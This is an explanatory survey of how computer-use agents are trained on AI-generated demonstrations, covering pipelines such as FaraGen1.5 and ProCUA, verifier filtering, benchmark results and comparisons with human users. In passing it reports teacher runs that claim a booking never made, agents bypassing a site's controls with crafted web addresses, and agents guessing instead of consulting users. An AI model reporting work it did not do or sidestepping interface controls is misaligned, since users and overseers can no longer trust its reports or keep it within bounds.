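# Computer-use agents trained on generated demonstrations: the gap to real users and interfaces, and the handling of atypical situations

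## Computer-use agents, demonstrations and distribution shift

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by looking at a screen or page and issuing clicks, keystrokes and similar actions. A user might ask it to file an expense claim or cancel a subscription, which it does through the same websites, phone apps and desktop programs that a person would use. Claude Cowork from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are commercial examples. Developers increasingly train these agents on examples produced by other AI models instead of people, often on imitation websites with a language model playing the customer. Real users then run the agent on real interfaces. Any difference between the situations it trained on and those it meets in use is a distribution shift.

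### How an agent acts and how it learns

The agent works in a loop. It receives an observation (a screenshot, the page's HTML, or both), generates some text reasoning, and issues an action such as a click. The interface changes and the agent receives a new observation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of acting without full information. At step $t$ the environment has a state $s_t$, and the agent gets only a partial observation $o_t$ of it. The state of an airline's site includes the number of seats left and when the user's login will expire, and a screenshot may show neither. So the agent has to choose each action based on its history $h_t$, everything it has observed and done so far. Its policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each possible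 next action $a_t$ given that history.

The recorded sequence of screens and actions from one attempt at a task is a trajectory. A trajectory that serves as an example to imitate is a demonstration, and if an AI model produced it, a generated demonstration. Behaviour cloning is the plainest way to learn from one. Training cuts the demonstration into steps and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that, in each recorded situation, the demonstrator's next action becomes more probable. Over a set of demonstrations $D$ it maximises

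$$\sum_{\tau \in D}\;\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

A 30-step booking thus yields 30 separate prediction tasks. The formula does not measure whether the booking succeeded. It penalizes the model for clicking a different button that would have worked just as well, and rewards it for copying a pointless detour. The sum also covers only the situations that the demonstrator reached, so an agent that strays from them has no examples to follow, and its errors can accumulate.

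Reinforcement learning lets the agent act for itself and makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In one widely used version, group relative policy optimization, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt is judged against the group's average reward. If every attempt fails, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that task. This is one reason to start with demonstrations, which can improve a model enough that some attempts succeed. Li and colleagues describe the traditional approach as training a smaller model to copy the trajectories of a stronger teacher model, with recent work moving towards reinforcement learning. Distribution shift remains a problem with reinforcement learning because the agent usually practises in a simulation.

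### Why developers turned to generated demonstrations

Recording human demonstrations is slow. The research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators found that the median task in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a test made of long office and household workflows, takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Recording a thousand tasks of that length would take about 1,600 hours of skilled work, not counting checks. Software, by contrast, can run many sessions at once, at any hour.

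Whether generating demonstrations with a model is also cheaper than paying a person depends on the task. Steel.dev, which keeps leaderboards of agents, puts the cost of running Claude Opus 4.7 once through the test's 108 tasks at about $3,870, or $36 a task. The model fully completed only 13.9% of them, so each complete trajectory cost nearly $260. A later agent from the company Simular cost $15.70 a task and completed 28.25%, or about $56 per complete trajectory. A person paid $30 an hour would cost $48 for the median task. The saving is therefore doubtful on workflows this long, but much more plausible on the two-minute tasks of the original OSWorld test, at which models now rarely fail.

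Logins and irreversible actions are also reasons to train agents in simulated environments. A recording of someone using their bank's website contains their account details, and companies seldom share recordings of real workflows, partly because of the sensitive data in them. Demonstrating a purchase on a live site requires buying something, and each practice booking then has to be cancelled. Li and colleagues list cost, safety and privacy among the reasons for training in simulation. Developers can reset a replica site, a working imitation of a real website, after each attempt.

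These are two separate substitutions, a model for the person and a replica for the site, and either can be made without the other. People can record demonstrations on a replica, and a teacher model can work on the live web. When an agent trained on generated data does badly in use, it is useful to know which substitution caused the problem.

### Four places where synthetic data can differ

Writing down the probability of a trajectory helps to keep the possible causes apart. Let $u_0$ be the user's request and $u_{t+1}$ whatever the user says after step $t$, which is mostly nothing. Let $s_t$ be the full state of the machine and the site, with the screen as its visible part, and let $\pi_D$ be the demonstrator's policy. If the next state depends only on the current state and the action, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is

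$$P(\tau)=\underbrace{P(u_0)\prod_t P(u_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}_{\text{request and replies}}\times\underbrace{P(s_0\mid u_0)}_{\text{starting state}}\times\underbrace{\prod_t \pi_D(a_t\mid h_t)}_{\text{demonstrator}}\times\underbrace{\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}_{\text{interface}}$$

where $h_t$ now includes the user's words as well as the screens and actions. Real sessions have one version of each factor and synthetic sessions another. A developer can change any one of them and leave the other three alone.

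When a person works on a live site in their own browser but a language model wrote the request, only the request differs from real life. XLANG Lab's team tried language-model proposals when collecting tasks for *OSWORLD 2.0* and found that many strung unrelated operations into shallow workflows. The accompanying input files were also unrealistic, which is a fault in the starting state. The team still used the proposals for ideas, but people designed nearly all the tasks.

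Even when a request is genuine, the starting state can be unrealistic if the session opens on a blank machine. Real users have half-finished drafts, old messages and many open tabs. XLANG Lab's annotators took care to include these and to keep names, dates and amounts consistent across them.

Replacing the person with a teacher model changes only the demonstrator's factor if the model works on the live site from the user's own request and browser. The interface's factor changes when a person works on a replica. XLANG Lab's team built 31 replica sites to avoid shifting layouts, anti-bot blocks and histories that nobody can reproduce. These are nuisances in a test, but they are also part of how live websites respond.

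The factors cause different problems in behaviour cloning. The model learns to copy only the demonstrator's actions, while the request, the starting state and the interface help determine which situations it practises in. If a replica of an interface never fails, the agent gets no practice at handling failures. A demonstrator with bad habits teaches them to the agent in situations it will meet every day. The demonstrator also influences which situations come up, because someone who never opens the wrong menu never shows how to get out of it.

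Robotics has an older version of this analysis. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) divides the difference between a simulator and the world mainly into a dynamics gap, in how the state changes, and a perception gap, in what the sensors report. This division leaves out the demonstrator because it compares environments rather than sets of recordings. The paper treats human behaviour as one modelling problem among many, whereas on a computer the user sets the task and can change it halfway through.

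They also separate the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's results in simulation and in the world. The term "sim-to-real gap" often covers both. A robust policy can transfer well from a crude simulator, while a policy that exploits a small inaccuracy can fail in the world even if the simulator is very good. Similarly, evidence that generated demonstrations look unlike human ones does not yet show that they make worse agents.

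### Booking a flight

A generated demonstration of a flight booking might start with a request that specifies the airports, date, cabin and number of passengers. The session opens on a replica airline site with the user already logged in. The teacher model fills in the form, picks the cheapest nonstop flight and pays. A verifier (a program or model that decides whether a trajectory succeeded and may enter the training data) then confirms that the right booking exists.

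In the real session the user types "get me to Denver for the wedding, mid-March, not too early". This vagueness is part of the request, and so is the user's answer if the agent asks which day the wedding is. A simulated user, a language model playing the person, might answer more fully or patiently than a busy human would.

A cookie banner covers the search form when the browser has no record of the user's consent, so whether an agent sees the banner depends on both the starting state and the interface. If the replica's programmers left the banner out, no starting state will produce it, and a developer can clear the cookies before every training session without ever showing the agent a banner.

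The agent chooses 14 March, but the last seat sells while it is entering the passenger's name. The sold-out date belongs to the interface's response: the same click that led to a payment page in training now leads to a sold-out message. The agent tries another date, and at checkout the site asks for a password because the user's login expired the week before. The expired login belongs to the starting state, since it predates the session, but it is easy to mistake for the interface's response because it shows up only at checkout. If the session had timed out while the agent was comparing fares, the timeout would belong to the interface's response.

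The demonstrator's factor covers how someone responds to the four complications, but it produces none of them. One person might dismiss the banner without reading it, try the 13th, and check with the family before paying, while a teacher model might book the next available date without asking anyone. An agent that copied only the clean session has no example of either response. For that agent, all four complications are atypical states, meaning screens or situations that are rare or absent in its training data, so it has to rely on what it learned elsewhere.

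### The tests and the current scores

A handful of benchmarks recur in research on these agents, and they differ in which factors they keep real.

- **OSWorld** has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs on an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine, or 361 without the Google Drive tasks, which XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site allows testers to leave out.
- **WebVoyager** sets tasks on 15 popular live websites and, as HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?* describes it, has the model GPT-4V judge the results.
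- **Online-Mind2Web** has 300 tasks on 136 live websites.
- **WebArena** has hundreds of everyday tasks on self-hosted mock sites, among them a shop, a forum and a code repository.
- **AndroidWorld** has 116 tasks in 20 apps on an emulated Android phone.
- **tau-bench** puts an agent in customer service for a shop or an airline, where it talks to a simulated user and changes records through function calls, without a screen.

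The top scores on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected edition of OSWorld, leave little room for improvement. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from 7 August, lists Intelligence-Indeed Agent first, at 90.2%. Claude Fable 5, a general model working from the screen alone, reached 86.0% in a single run. Steel.dev lists Anthropic's own average for the model over five runs as 85.0%.

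OSWorld 2.0 is harder. Its tasks run across desktop programs and the 31 replica sites, with a simulated user to consult and, in some tasks, messages that arrive partway through. Scoring uses about 27 checkpoints per task. The partial score is the share of checkpoints that the agent reached, and the strict score counts only tasks with every checkpoint passed. The leading results that Steel.dev had collected by late November 2026 include these:

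| System | Partial | Strict | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given | OpenAI, on the offline subset |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's authors |

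The last row was the best result when the benchmark came out in June. The rows can't be ranked exactly because the releases, subsets and graders differ. Still, the strict score roughly doubled in about five months and the cost of a success fell, so figures from the summer have dated quickly. The newest result is on a later version, OSWorld 2.1. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 89% partial and 55% strict on it, against 87% and 53% for the best earlier Claude model.

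The leaderboards list step limits, reasoning effort and grading versions for these systems, but not how much of each model's training came from recordings of people, generated demonstrations or reinforcement learning. Readers therefore cannot tell from the scores what generated demonstrations contributed.

XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the other models tested handled individual clicks and code well. But they guessed when they should have asked the user, missed information that arrived mid-task, and did worst when a task depended on hidden state they had to infer. They used under 7% of their budget to find and fix their own errors.

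## How demonstrations are generated and what the process leaves out

To generate a demonstration, a developer needs a task, somewhere to attempt it, a teacher model to make the attempt, and a way to decide whether the attempt is worth imitating. Microsoft's pipeline, FaraGen1.5, is a good example because Microsoft has published the details of each stage. FaraGen1.5 supplied most of the training data for Fara1.5, a family of small web agents that Microsoft released in 2026.

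### Microsoft's FaraGen1.5

On live sites, the process starts from a website rather than from a person who wants something. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, give a language model a summary of the site and several settings sampled by a program: the length of the task (six levels, from under five steps to more than 50), the phrasing (such as formal, casual or ambiguous), the kind of interaction with the user, and whether the task is possible at all. The model then chooses one of 15 intents and one of eight personas, such as a busy professional or a student on a budget, and writes a matching request. One request is "new listings near miami beach with pool maybe condo or house". A second model discards tasks without a clear goal but keeps vague ones that it rates as realistic. The requests can therefore be messy, but only in ways that the menus and the models allow.

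GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, then attempts the task as the teacher. It succeeds on 83% of Online-Mind2Web, against 67% for the team of agents that Microsoft used before, so fewer attempts are wasted. Microsoft forbids it to bypass the site's own controls by composing a complicated web address, because smaller models find this hard to copy and would miss out on practice with the page. The trained 9-billion-parameter agent still does something similar in one published run, where it opens LinkedIn with a ready-made search address. The teacher also may not create accounts, post on forums or do anything else irreversible on a live site.

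When GPT-5.4 lacks information, it can ask a simulated user. On a live site, a simulated user who answers "yes, go ahead" could trigger a real purchase, so a separate model checks each question first. It allows questions about filtering, sorting and preferences. If a question concerns a login, a registration, a checkout, a message to somebody or sensitive personal details, the session ends and the pipeline discards it. In the flight booking, "Which day is the wedding?" would probably pass, whereas "Shall I pay now?" would end the session. The simulated user can also add a follow-up request once the teacher considers a task finished, and most of the multi-turn examples come from these follow-ups.

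Each remaining trajectory must pass three verifiers. For correctness on live sites, a language-model judge writes a rubric for the task and scores the steps against it, with a pass mark of 0.8. On replica sites, the pipeline can compare the database before and after, and a judge confirms that the intended records changed and no others. The efficiency verifier checks for loops and unnecessary actions and rates the trajectory from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

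The last verifier checks critical points, moments when an agent should consult the user before acting. What the agent should do depends on which of three things the user has already given: permission for the irreversible step, the task details, and the necessary personal information. This makes eight combinations. If a user writes only "book me a flight", the agent should ask for the missing details, fill them in, and ask again before submitting. If the user has supplied everything and said to submit, the agent should submit without asking. The verifier rejects trajectories that pass a critical point without the user's approval.

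By May 2026 the pipeline had accumulated about 1.57 million steps. Fara1.5's training mix is 60.0% trajectories from live sites, 12.8% trajectories from replica sites, and 12.5% form filling and interaction with users combined. Most of the rest teaches narrower skills: locating an element on the screen (8.8%), answering questions about images (4.9%) and dragging (0.8%). Instruction following and safety examples together make up 0.1%. Examples of an approved purchase or a sent email have to come from the replica sites. Microsoft built six of these, including an email client, a calendar and a marketplace.

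The trained 9-billion-parameter agent completes 63.4% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 34.1% for its predecessor, Fara-7B. Microsoft changed the underlying model, the teacher, the tasks and the verifiers all at once, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the filtering.

### NVIDIA's ProCUA

ProCUA, a set of 93,000 desktop trajectories from NVIDIA, relies on a check before the attempt instead of after it. In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) start each session on a Linux desktop with real content: one of 912 spreadsheets from Excel forums, presentations from a research archive, or one of OSWorld's own set-ups. Kimi-K2.5, an open Chinese model, receives the first screenshot and a description of the machine's set-up, then proposes a goal and five yes-or-no requirements.

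For a goal such as adding a revenue chart to the quarterly report, these might include whether the file Q3.xlsx is on the desktop, whether the spreadsheet program is installed and whether the screen is unlocked. The same model, under a different prompt, then gives each requirement $r_i$ a verdict $v_i$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The goal goes ahead only if

$$v_1 \, v_2 \, v_3 \, v_4 \, v_5 = 1$$

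The pipeline rejects a proposed goal if any verdict is "no". It then passes the verdicts back to the model, which proposes another goal, up to a set number of rounds.

ProCUA's check is designed to remove infeasible goals because they waste computing time and can teach an agent to invent files that don't exist. But real users do ask for files they have renamed or deleted, and an agent has to learn to tell them it can't find the file. Microsoft deliberately samples some impossible tasks. Requirements such as an unlocked screen also exclude sessions that begin in an awkward state. NVIDIA ran the check on only part of the released data, so some infeasible goals may remain in the rest.

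Jung and colleagues used Kimi-K2.5 both to propose goals and to act on them so that the planner's ability would match the actor's. A strong planner can set goals that a weaker actor cannot reach. Using one model, however, limits the tasks to those Kimi-K2.5 estimates it can do. If it misreads a screen when proposing a goal, it may also misread that screen when checking the requirements.

Kimi-K2.5 also labels each of its own runs a success or failure at the end. Jung and colleagues suggest that later users could filter on this label, but they do not mention removing the failed runs. The data are therefore less tidy than Microsoft's. About 64% of 5,000 sampled trajectories looped back to an earlier screen at least once. In one of them, a keyboard shortcut for saving an email draft brings up an error dialog, and the agent has to dismiss it and try again. FaraGen1.5's efficiency verifier checks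 for such loops. Training UI-TARS 7B, an open agent, on ProCUA raised its OSWorld score from 26.3% to 45.0%, so even quite untidy data can be useful. Part of the gain may be due to the sessions that began from OSWorld's own set-ups.

### Other ways of finding a task

Both pipelines generate the goal first. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *ANCHOR* that this makes the data depend on the teacher's competence, because the teacher's failures skew the collection towards easier tasks and the model that proposes tasks can only cover the parts of a program it has information about. Several groups have tried to get their tasks from other sources.

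**Tutorial replay** generates demonstrations from how-to guides. A language model turns each guide into a task with steps, and an agent carries them out. *GUI-ReWalk* (Lin, Liu et al., 2025) reports that AgentTrek, a prominent example, has 10,398 tasks with an average of 12.1 steps. These tasks have an advantage over invented ones because somebody presumably needed help with each of them. But the method can't cover software that has no guide, and a guide normally describes what happens when everything works.

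With **exploration followed by labelling**, nobody has to think of the task in advance. In OS-Genesis, a program clicks around an app, and a language model then writes a request that those clicks would have fulfilled. But according to *HATS* (Shao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), over 70% of the traces from this kind of exploration amount to trivial actions such as opening a menu or going back.

**GUI-ReWalk**, from ByteDance, begins with a random walk in which every type of action available on the screen is equally likely. A language model then infers a plausible goal from where the walk ends and pursues it, sometimes continuing with a related task in another app. The random phase can reach parts of an app that a goal-directed model would never visit. But presses of the phone's back button make up only 0.32% of the mobile actions in the data, although some clicks may be on back arrows inside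 apps.

ANCHOR builds new demonstrations from ones that people have checked. Strong agents solve 168 tasks from OSWorld and its Windows counterpart, annotators reject any run with detours or harmful side effects, and the shortest remaining run for each task becomes a seed. GPT-5.1 then picks three to five points in each seed where the screen changes a lot, such as when an options window opens, and proposes new tasks that could begin there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out these tasks. This produced 1,777 successful trajectories at $0.47 each. Every trajectory begins with steps from a seed, so its opening steps contain no mistakes.

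**HATS** searches for actions whose meaning is ambiguous. Examples are identical plus icons that do different things on different screens, or a button that works only after some earlier step. After exploring, a language model writes an instruction for a sequence of actions $A$, and an agent follows that instruction, which produces a second sequence $B$. The recall $R(A,B)$ is the share of the actions in $A$ that $B$ reproduces. The search then receives the reward

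$$r = \frac{1}{R(A,B) + 0.01}$$

An instruction that reproduces 90% of the actions scores about 1.1, and one that reproduces 25% scores about 3.8, so the search keeps returning to places where instructions go wrong. A language model rewrites a poor instruction and tries again, but HATS discards the trajectory if recall stays under 0.7. The search therefore favors the material most likely to be discarded. In one test, three rounds of rewriting raised average recall from 0.26 to 0.40, still well below the threshold.

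The methods' reported results look like this, with "goal-first data" meaning demonstrations for which a model wrote the task in advance:

| Method | Reported by | Model and test | Before training | Goal-first data | This method's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis | Shao and colleagues | InternVL2-4B, AndroidWorld | 1.0% | 7.9% | 11.3% |
| HATS | Shao and colleagues | InternVL2-4B, AndroidWorld | 1.0% | 7.9% | 22.6% |
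| ANCHOR | Wei and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, OSWorld (214 tasks) | 16.8% | 17.8% | 20.6% |
| GUI-ReWalk | Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GUI-Odyssey | 46.3% | not given | 64.2% |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the methods. InternVL2-4B could do almost nothing on a phone before training, so any relevant data was likely to help it. ANCHOR's lead over goal-first data is six tasks out of 214. The most informative comparison is between HATS and OS-Genesis, which used the same model and 1,000 trajectories each. HATS scored twice as high, but it uses more computation per trajectory.

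GUI-Odyssey is a different kind of test that scores single steps against recorded phone sessions, so an agent's mistakes don't affect later steps. GUI-ReWalk's results on AndroidControl, another test of this kind, were also mixed. When the agent had only a general instruction, step success fell from 69.8% to 66.2%. When it had an instruction for each step, step success rose from 85.0% to 96.3%, which is puzzling because the agent chose the right type of action on only 91.7% of steps.

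### Changing the request to fit the attempt

Several pipelines rescue a failing attempt by changing what the user supposedly asked for. If ANCHOR's agent selects font size 19 when the task was to select 20, a model can change the task to selecting 19. GUI-ReWalk has a language model set a new goal whenever progress stalls.

*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a pipeline from Berkeley, does this within a longer chain of subtasks. A model proposes a simple task for a randomly assigned persona, an agent gets up to ten steps to do it, and the model then proposes a follow-up based on the current state of the desktop. If the agent finishes only part of a subtask, another model rewrites the description to match what the agent did. A final model merges the subtasks into a single request. The longest chains typically take 40 to 60 steps, and the average trajectory costs $0.60. Tasks can't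 involve logging in, as in Microsoft's live-site data, and they also can't involve sending email.

Rewriting the request is a sensible way to save data, because the actions in the finished example do fulfil the rewritten request and the agent can practise on screens that the pipeline would otherwise have discarded. But the demonstration no longer shows anyone noticing that the font is 19 and changing it to 20. Lin and colleagues call their version "task recovery", although it doesn't involve getting back to a state from which the original task can be completed. If an agent runs into trouble and looks up hotels instead, it doesn't help a traveller who needs to be in Denver.

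### How filtering thins out atypical states

Suppose a pop-up appears in 5% of a teacher's attempts, and the teacher succeeds in 40% of those attempts and 80% of the rest (all these numbers are invented). Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 have a pop-up and 20 of those succeed, while 760 of the other 950 succeed. A correctness verifier that makes no mistakes accepts 780 trajectories, of which 20, or 2.6%, have a pop-up.

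An efficiency verifier then keeps 90% of the trajectories without a pop-up but only half of those with one, because dealing with a pop-up takes extra steps. That leaves 684 trajectories without a pop-up and 10 with one, so the pop-up share is now 1.4%, less than a third of what it was at the start.

In general, if atypical states have a share $p$ of the attempts and $p'$ of the accepted data, then

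$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a_{\text{atypical}}}{a_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

where each $a$ is the fraction of attempts that the filters accept. In the example the fractions are 20% and 72%. Running the pipeline for longer would yield more pop-ups in total, but their share would stay at 1.4%. To bring it back up to 5%, the developer would have to make pop-ups appear in about 16% of attempts.

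The pop-ups that remain after filtering are also the easy ones. A trajectory probably passed both verifiers if the teacher closed the pop-up with its first click, but probably failed on efficiency if the teacher needed four tries, although a student model would have had more to learn from the longer trajectory.

How much this matters depends on the two acceptance rates. A strong teacher such as GPT-5.4 may dismiss a cookie banner with one click almost every time, so filtering would hardly change the number of banners in the data. The loss should be greatest for states that the teacher handles badly. Even then, atypical states do not disappear completely. In a run that Awadallah and colleagues publish, the 9-billion-parameter agent correctly reports that a hotel is sold out, although the request had told it what to do in that case.

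Verifiers may also reject successful runs because the screen looks unusual. Xie and colleagues took runs that people had confirmed as successful and made irrelevant changes to them, such as resizing a window or opening extra tabs. Their verifier rejected 6% of the altered runs. It might have rejected some of them without the changes, but if the changes caused the rejections, such a filter removes some successful runs on cluttered desktops as well as failures.

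In *SEE*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately keep interruptions in their pipeline. They explore phone apps and map which actions lead from one screen to another. When a permission dialog, service agreement or notification appears, they record the interruption and the way out of it as normal transitions. They then generate tasks by choosing several target screens and finding a path through the map that connects them. The training set has 3,237 trajectories, averaging 14.8 steps.

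Training on this data raised the step success of Qwen3-VL-4B from 62.6% to 77.3% on apps outside the training set, and from 60.1% to 67.8% on AndroidControl with general instructions. These scores also reflect the data's length and crowded screens, so we can't tell from them how much the interruptions contributed. The map also suits permission dialogs, which usually follow a particular tap, better than notifications, which can arrive on any screen.

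### The case for filtering, and what to do with failures

Behaviour cloning copies pointless detours, so a student trained on unfiltered data repeats the teacher's wasted steps when it works for users. Runs in which the teacher reports a booking it never made are worse, because imitating them trains the student to report invented facts. Awadallah and colleagues point out that no single verifier catches all of these faults, because an efficient trajectory can still end in a made-up answer, and a correct one can include personal details that the agent should have asked the user for.

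Filtering does not entirely remove these problems. In Microsoft's error analysis of Online-Mind2Web, hallucinations were about twice as prevalent for the trained 9-billion-parameter agent (52.2%) as for GPT-5.4 (24.7%), although the agent had learned mainly from trajectories that passed all three verifiers. Some failures also pass the filter. When people reviewed 100 trajectories that ANCHOR's verifier had accepted, they disagreed with it on 13, mostly borderline cases. There would presumably be many more failures without a filter.

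There is little evidence on whether failed attempts are worth keeping. A direct test would be to train the same model twice on the same pool of attempts, once with the failures and once without, and compare the two on tasks with and without disruptions. Neither Microsoft nor NVIDIA reports such a comparison. ProCUA's gain on OSWorld came without an external success check, but there is no filtered version to compare it with.

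Wei and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of filtering. Their method, ANCHOR, rejects failed runs and also removes individual steps from successful ones when a language model judges that an action was unreasonable or doesn't match the change on the screen. Three models trained without this step-level filtering all did worse on OSWorld, scoring 19.2% instead of 20.6%, 7.0% instead of 7.9%, and 6.5% instead of 7.0%. But the differences amount to three, two and one of the 214 tasks. The experiment tested only the removal of steps from successful runs, so it doesn't show what models might have learned from failed ones.

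The evidence that the mix of the data matters is somewhat better. Jung and colleagues trained UI-TARS for about 700 steps on different selections from the same pool. Sampling trajectories evenly across combinations of applications gave a score of 30.9% on OSWorld, compared with 27.3% without balancing. Balancing by type of action lowered the score to 24.9%. Giving rare cases more weight can help or hurt, depending on what counts as rare, so restoring pop-ups to their natural share would not necessarily improve an agent.

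Training an agent to imitate an entire failed run is hard to justify, since its actions did not achieve the goal, but failures can still be useful. HATS uses its failures to guide the search without training on them. Developers can also introduce errors deliberately and record the recovery. ANCHOR filters individual steps. When the agent misclicks and then corrects itself, the filter removes the misclick from the training targets and keeps the correction, so a student model can learn to recover from the mistake without learning to make it.

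## How people's use of interfaces differs from agents' use

An agent trained on generated demonstrations copies the habits of its teacher model, and some of those habits differ from a person's. Researchers have compared agents with people by recording both on the same tasks and by testing how well a model can predict a real person's next click. Most of the agents they tested are commercial products or general-purpose models, and the studies do not report how much of the training data came from people. The comparisons can therefore show how agents behave, but not whether generated demonstrations caused that behavior.

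### The same tasks, done by people and by an agent

*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie et al., 2026) recorded 16 people doing 60 everyday tasks in Windows, such as making an Excel chart or adding a frying pan to a Walmart cart. Eight were sighted, and eight were blind or had low vision and mostly used screen readers, which read the interface aloud and take commands from the keyboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5, then the leading general model for computer use, attempted the same tasks.

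The sighted users completed 99% of the tasks, taking 92 seconds and about 73 mouse and keyboard actions on average. The agent completed 78%, averaging 325 seconds and about 105 actions. It scrolled less than half as much, used no keyboard shortcuts, and typed out long web addresses where people usually copied and pasted them.

People also differ from each other. One sighted participant added the frying pan to the cart with a typed search and a few clicks, taking 40 actions and 35 seconds. Another browsed and scrolled, taking 291 actions and 94 seconds. So it makes more sense to ask whether an agent differs from people more than people differ from each other.

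In October 2026, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, made that comparison using a method called MAP (Multi-level Action Parsing). They took 30 of the tasks, done by all 16 people and by the agent in two set-ups: one with mouse and keyboard, the other with the keyboard only and a screen reader running. MAP describes each recording at four levels:

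- **Operations** are the raw inputs, such as a click, a keypress or a scroll.
- **Functions and consequences** are what each input did, such as selecting a button and thereby closing a dialog. Clicking Save and pressing Ctrl+S are different operations with the same consequence.
- **Methods** are the procedures that a run of actions carries out, such as opening a file or formatting text. There are 13 of them.
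- **Goals** are the outcomes that several methods together achieve, such as adding a video to a presentation.

Fixed rules assign the operations and functions, and Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, assigns the rest. On average, the model's choice of method matched a human annotator's for 79.5% of the actions in a recording.

MAP then compares pairs of recordings in three ways. One is sequence similarity, which measures whether the steps come in the same order. An algorithm lines up the two recordings, leaving a gap where one has a step that the other lacks. The score is the percentage of positions that match. If a person points, clicks and types while the agent only clicks and types, two of the three positions match and the score is 67.

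Pattern similarity ignores the overall order and looks for shared habits. It counts how often each label, pair of labels and run of three labels occurs. For each length it then compares the two lists of counts, $x$ and $y$, by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The final score is a weighted average that favours the longer runs.

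Effort similarity compares the number of actions $a_s$ and the time $t_s$ that recordings $A$ and $B$ spend on each label $s$:

$$100\,\exp\!\left[-\frac{1}{100}\sum_s\left(1+\ln^2\frac{a_s^A+1}{a_s^B+1}\right)\left(1+\ln^2\frac{t_s^A+1}{t_s^B+1}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, every label adds at least 1 to the sum, so even two identical recordings score below 100. They score about 90 if they contain 10 labels and 74 if they contain 30. Levels have different numbers of labels, so their effort scores are hard to compare.

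In each cell of the table, the first number is how similar sighted users are to each other, and the second is how similar the mouse-and-keyboard agent is to those users.

| Level | Sequence | Pattern | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 52.9 / 34.7 | 86.2 / 42.8 | 72.8 / 25.6 |
| Methods | 72.0 / 68.9 | 76.8 / 73.5 | 78.1 / 68.5 |
| Goals | 72.2 / 74.4 | 77.5 / 77.5 | 64.8 / 62.2 |

In low-level actions such as clicking and typing, the agent's recurring patterns were only about half as similar to people's as people's were to each other (42.8 against 86.2). The scores were nearly equal for methods such as opening, editing and formatting (73.5 against 76.8), which the agent used in roughly the same proportions as people did.

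This convergence is less impressive than it looks, because there are only 13 methods to choose from and all the groups resemble one another. Across all pairings of sighted users, blind users and the two agent set-ups, the pattern scores for methods lie between 67.9 and 76.8. Sighted and blind users score 72.5, although the similarity of their operations is only 33.2. Since the measure barely separates mouse users from screen-reader users, it will probably miss subtler differences too.

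The labelling rules also hide error correction, the behaviour that matters most here. They instruct the language model not to start a new method for a correction or a retry, and to count any recovery as part of the procedure it supports. A person who picks the wrong font size and then corrects it therefore gets the same label, "format", as an agent that never notices the mistake.

### Corrections, asking for help and tidying up

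Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues report that the agents often left out things people did along the way, such as looking for help or closing extra windows and tabs. They counted 45 distinct goals for the mouse-and-keyboard agent compared with 86 for sighted users, and 35 for the keyboard-only agent compared with 88 for blind users.

These counts exaggerate the difference, because the 86 goals come from 240 recordings of eight people and the 45 from 30 recordings of one agent. People averaged about 1.5 to 1.6 goals per recording, so one person doing all 30 tasks would pursue fewer than 50, close to the agent's 45. The shortfall is clearer for the keyboard-only agent, which averaged 1.17 goals per recording. The kinds of goals the agents left out are more informative than the counts. Sighted users tended to check their work and manage their windows, while blind users more often looked for help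 online or from a screen-reader assistant.

The paper also concludes that agents make fewer corrections than people, but gives no count. The earlier *A11y-CUA* study, whose researchers watched the recordings, provides better evidence. When a familiar route failed, people tried another, such as the right-click menu instead of the toolbar. Blind users who took a wrong step usually selected the right item and carried on, whereas the keyboard-only agent often replayed a long series of keystrokes or started over. After a dialog appeared, the agent often kept sending commands to the wrong window.

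In every set-up, the agent also sometimes carried out all the intermediate steps but omitted the last one, for instance exporting a document to PDF without clicking Save. A similarity score can easily fail to reflect this. In 29 of the 30 MAP recordings, the mouse-and-keyboard agent's final goal was the one most common among people, yet it completed only 78% of the full set of 60 tasks. In MAP, it also examined its work more often than sighted users did, so frequent checking did not always help.

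Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model. Its 62.9% on OSWorld is far below the current leaders' scores, so newer agents may well click Save more reliably.

### Scrolling, typing and the pointer

A website that records the timing of every event reveals even larger differences in low-level operations. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built such a site and had 56 students and seven browsing agents use it to book a flight, shop, and reply in a forum. The agents included ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus and the open-source Skyvern. All seven completed the tasks.

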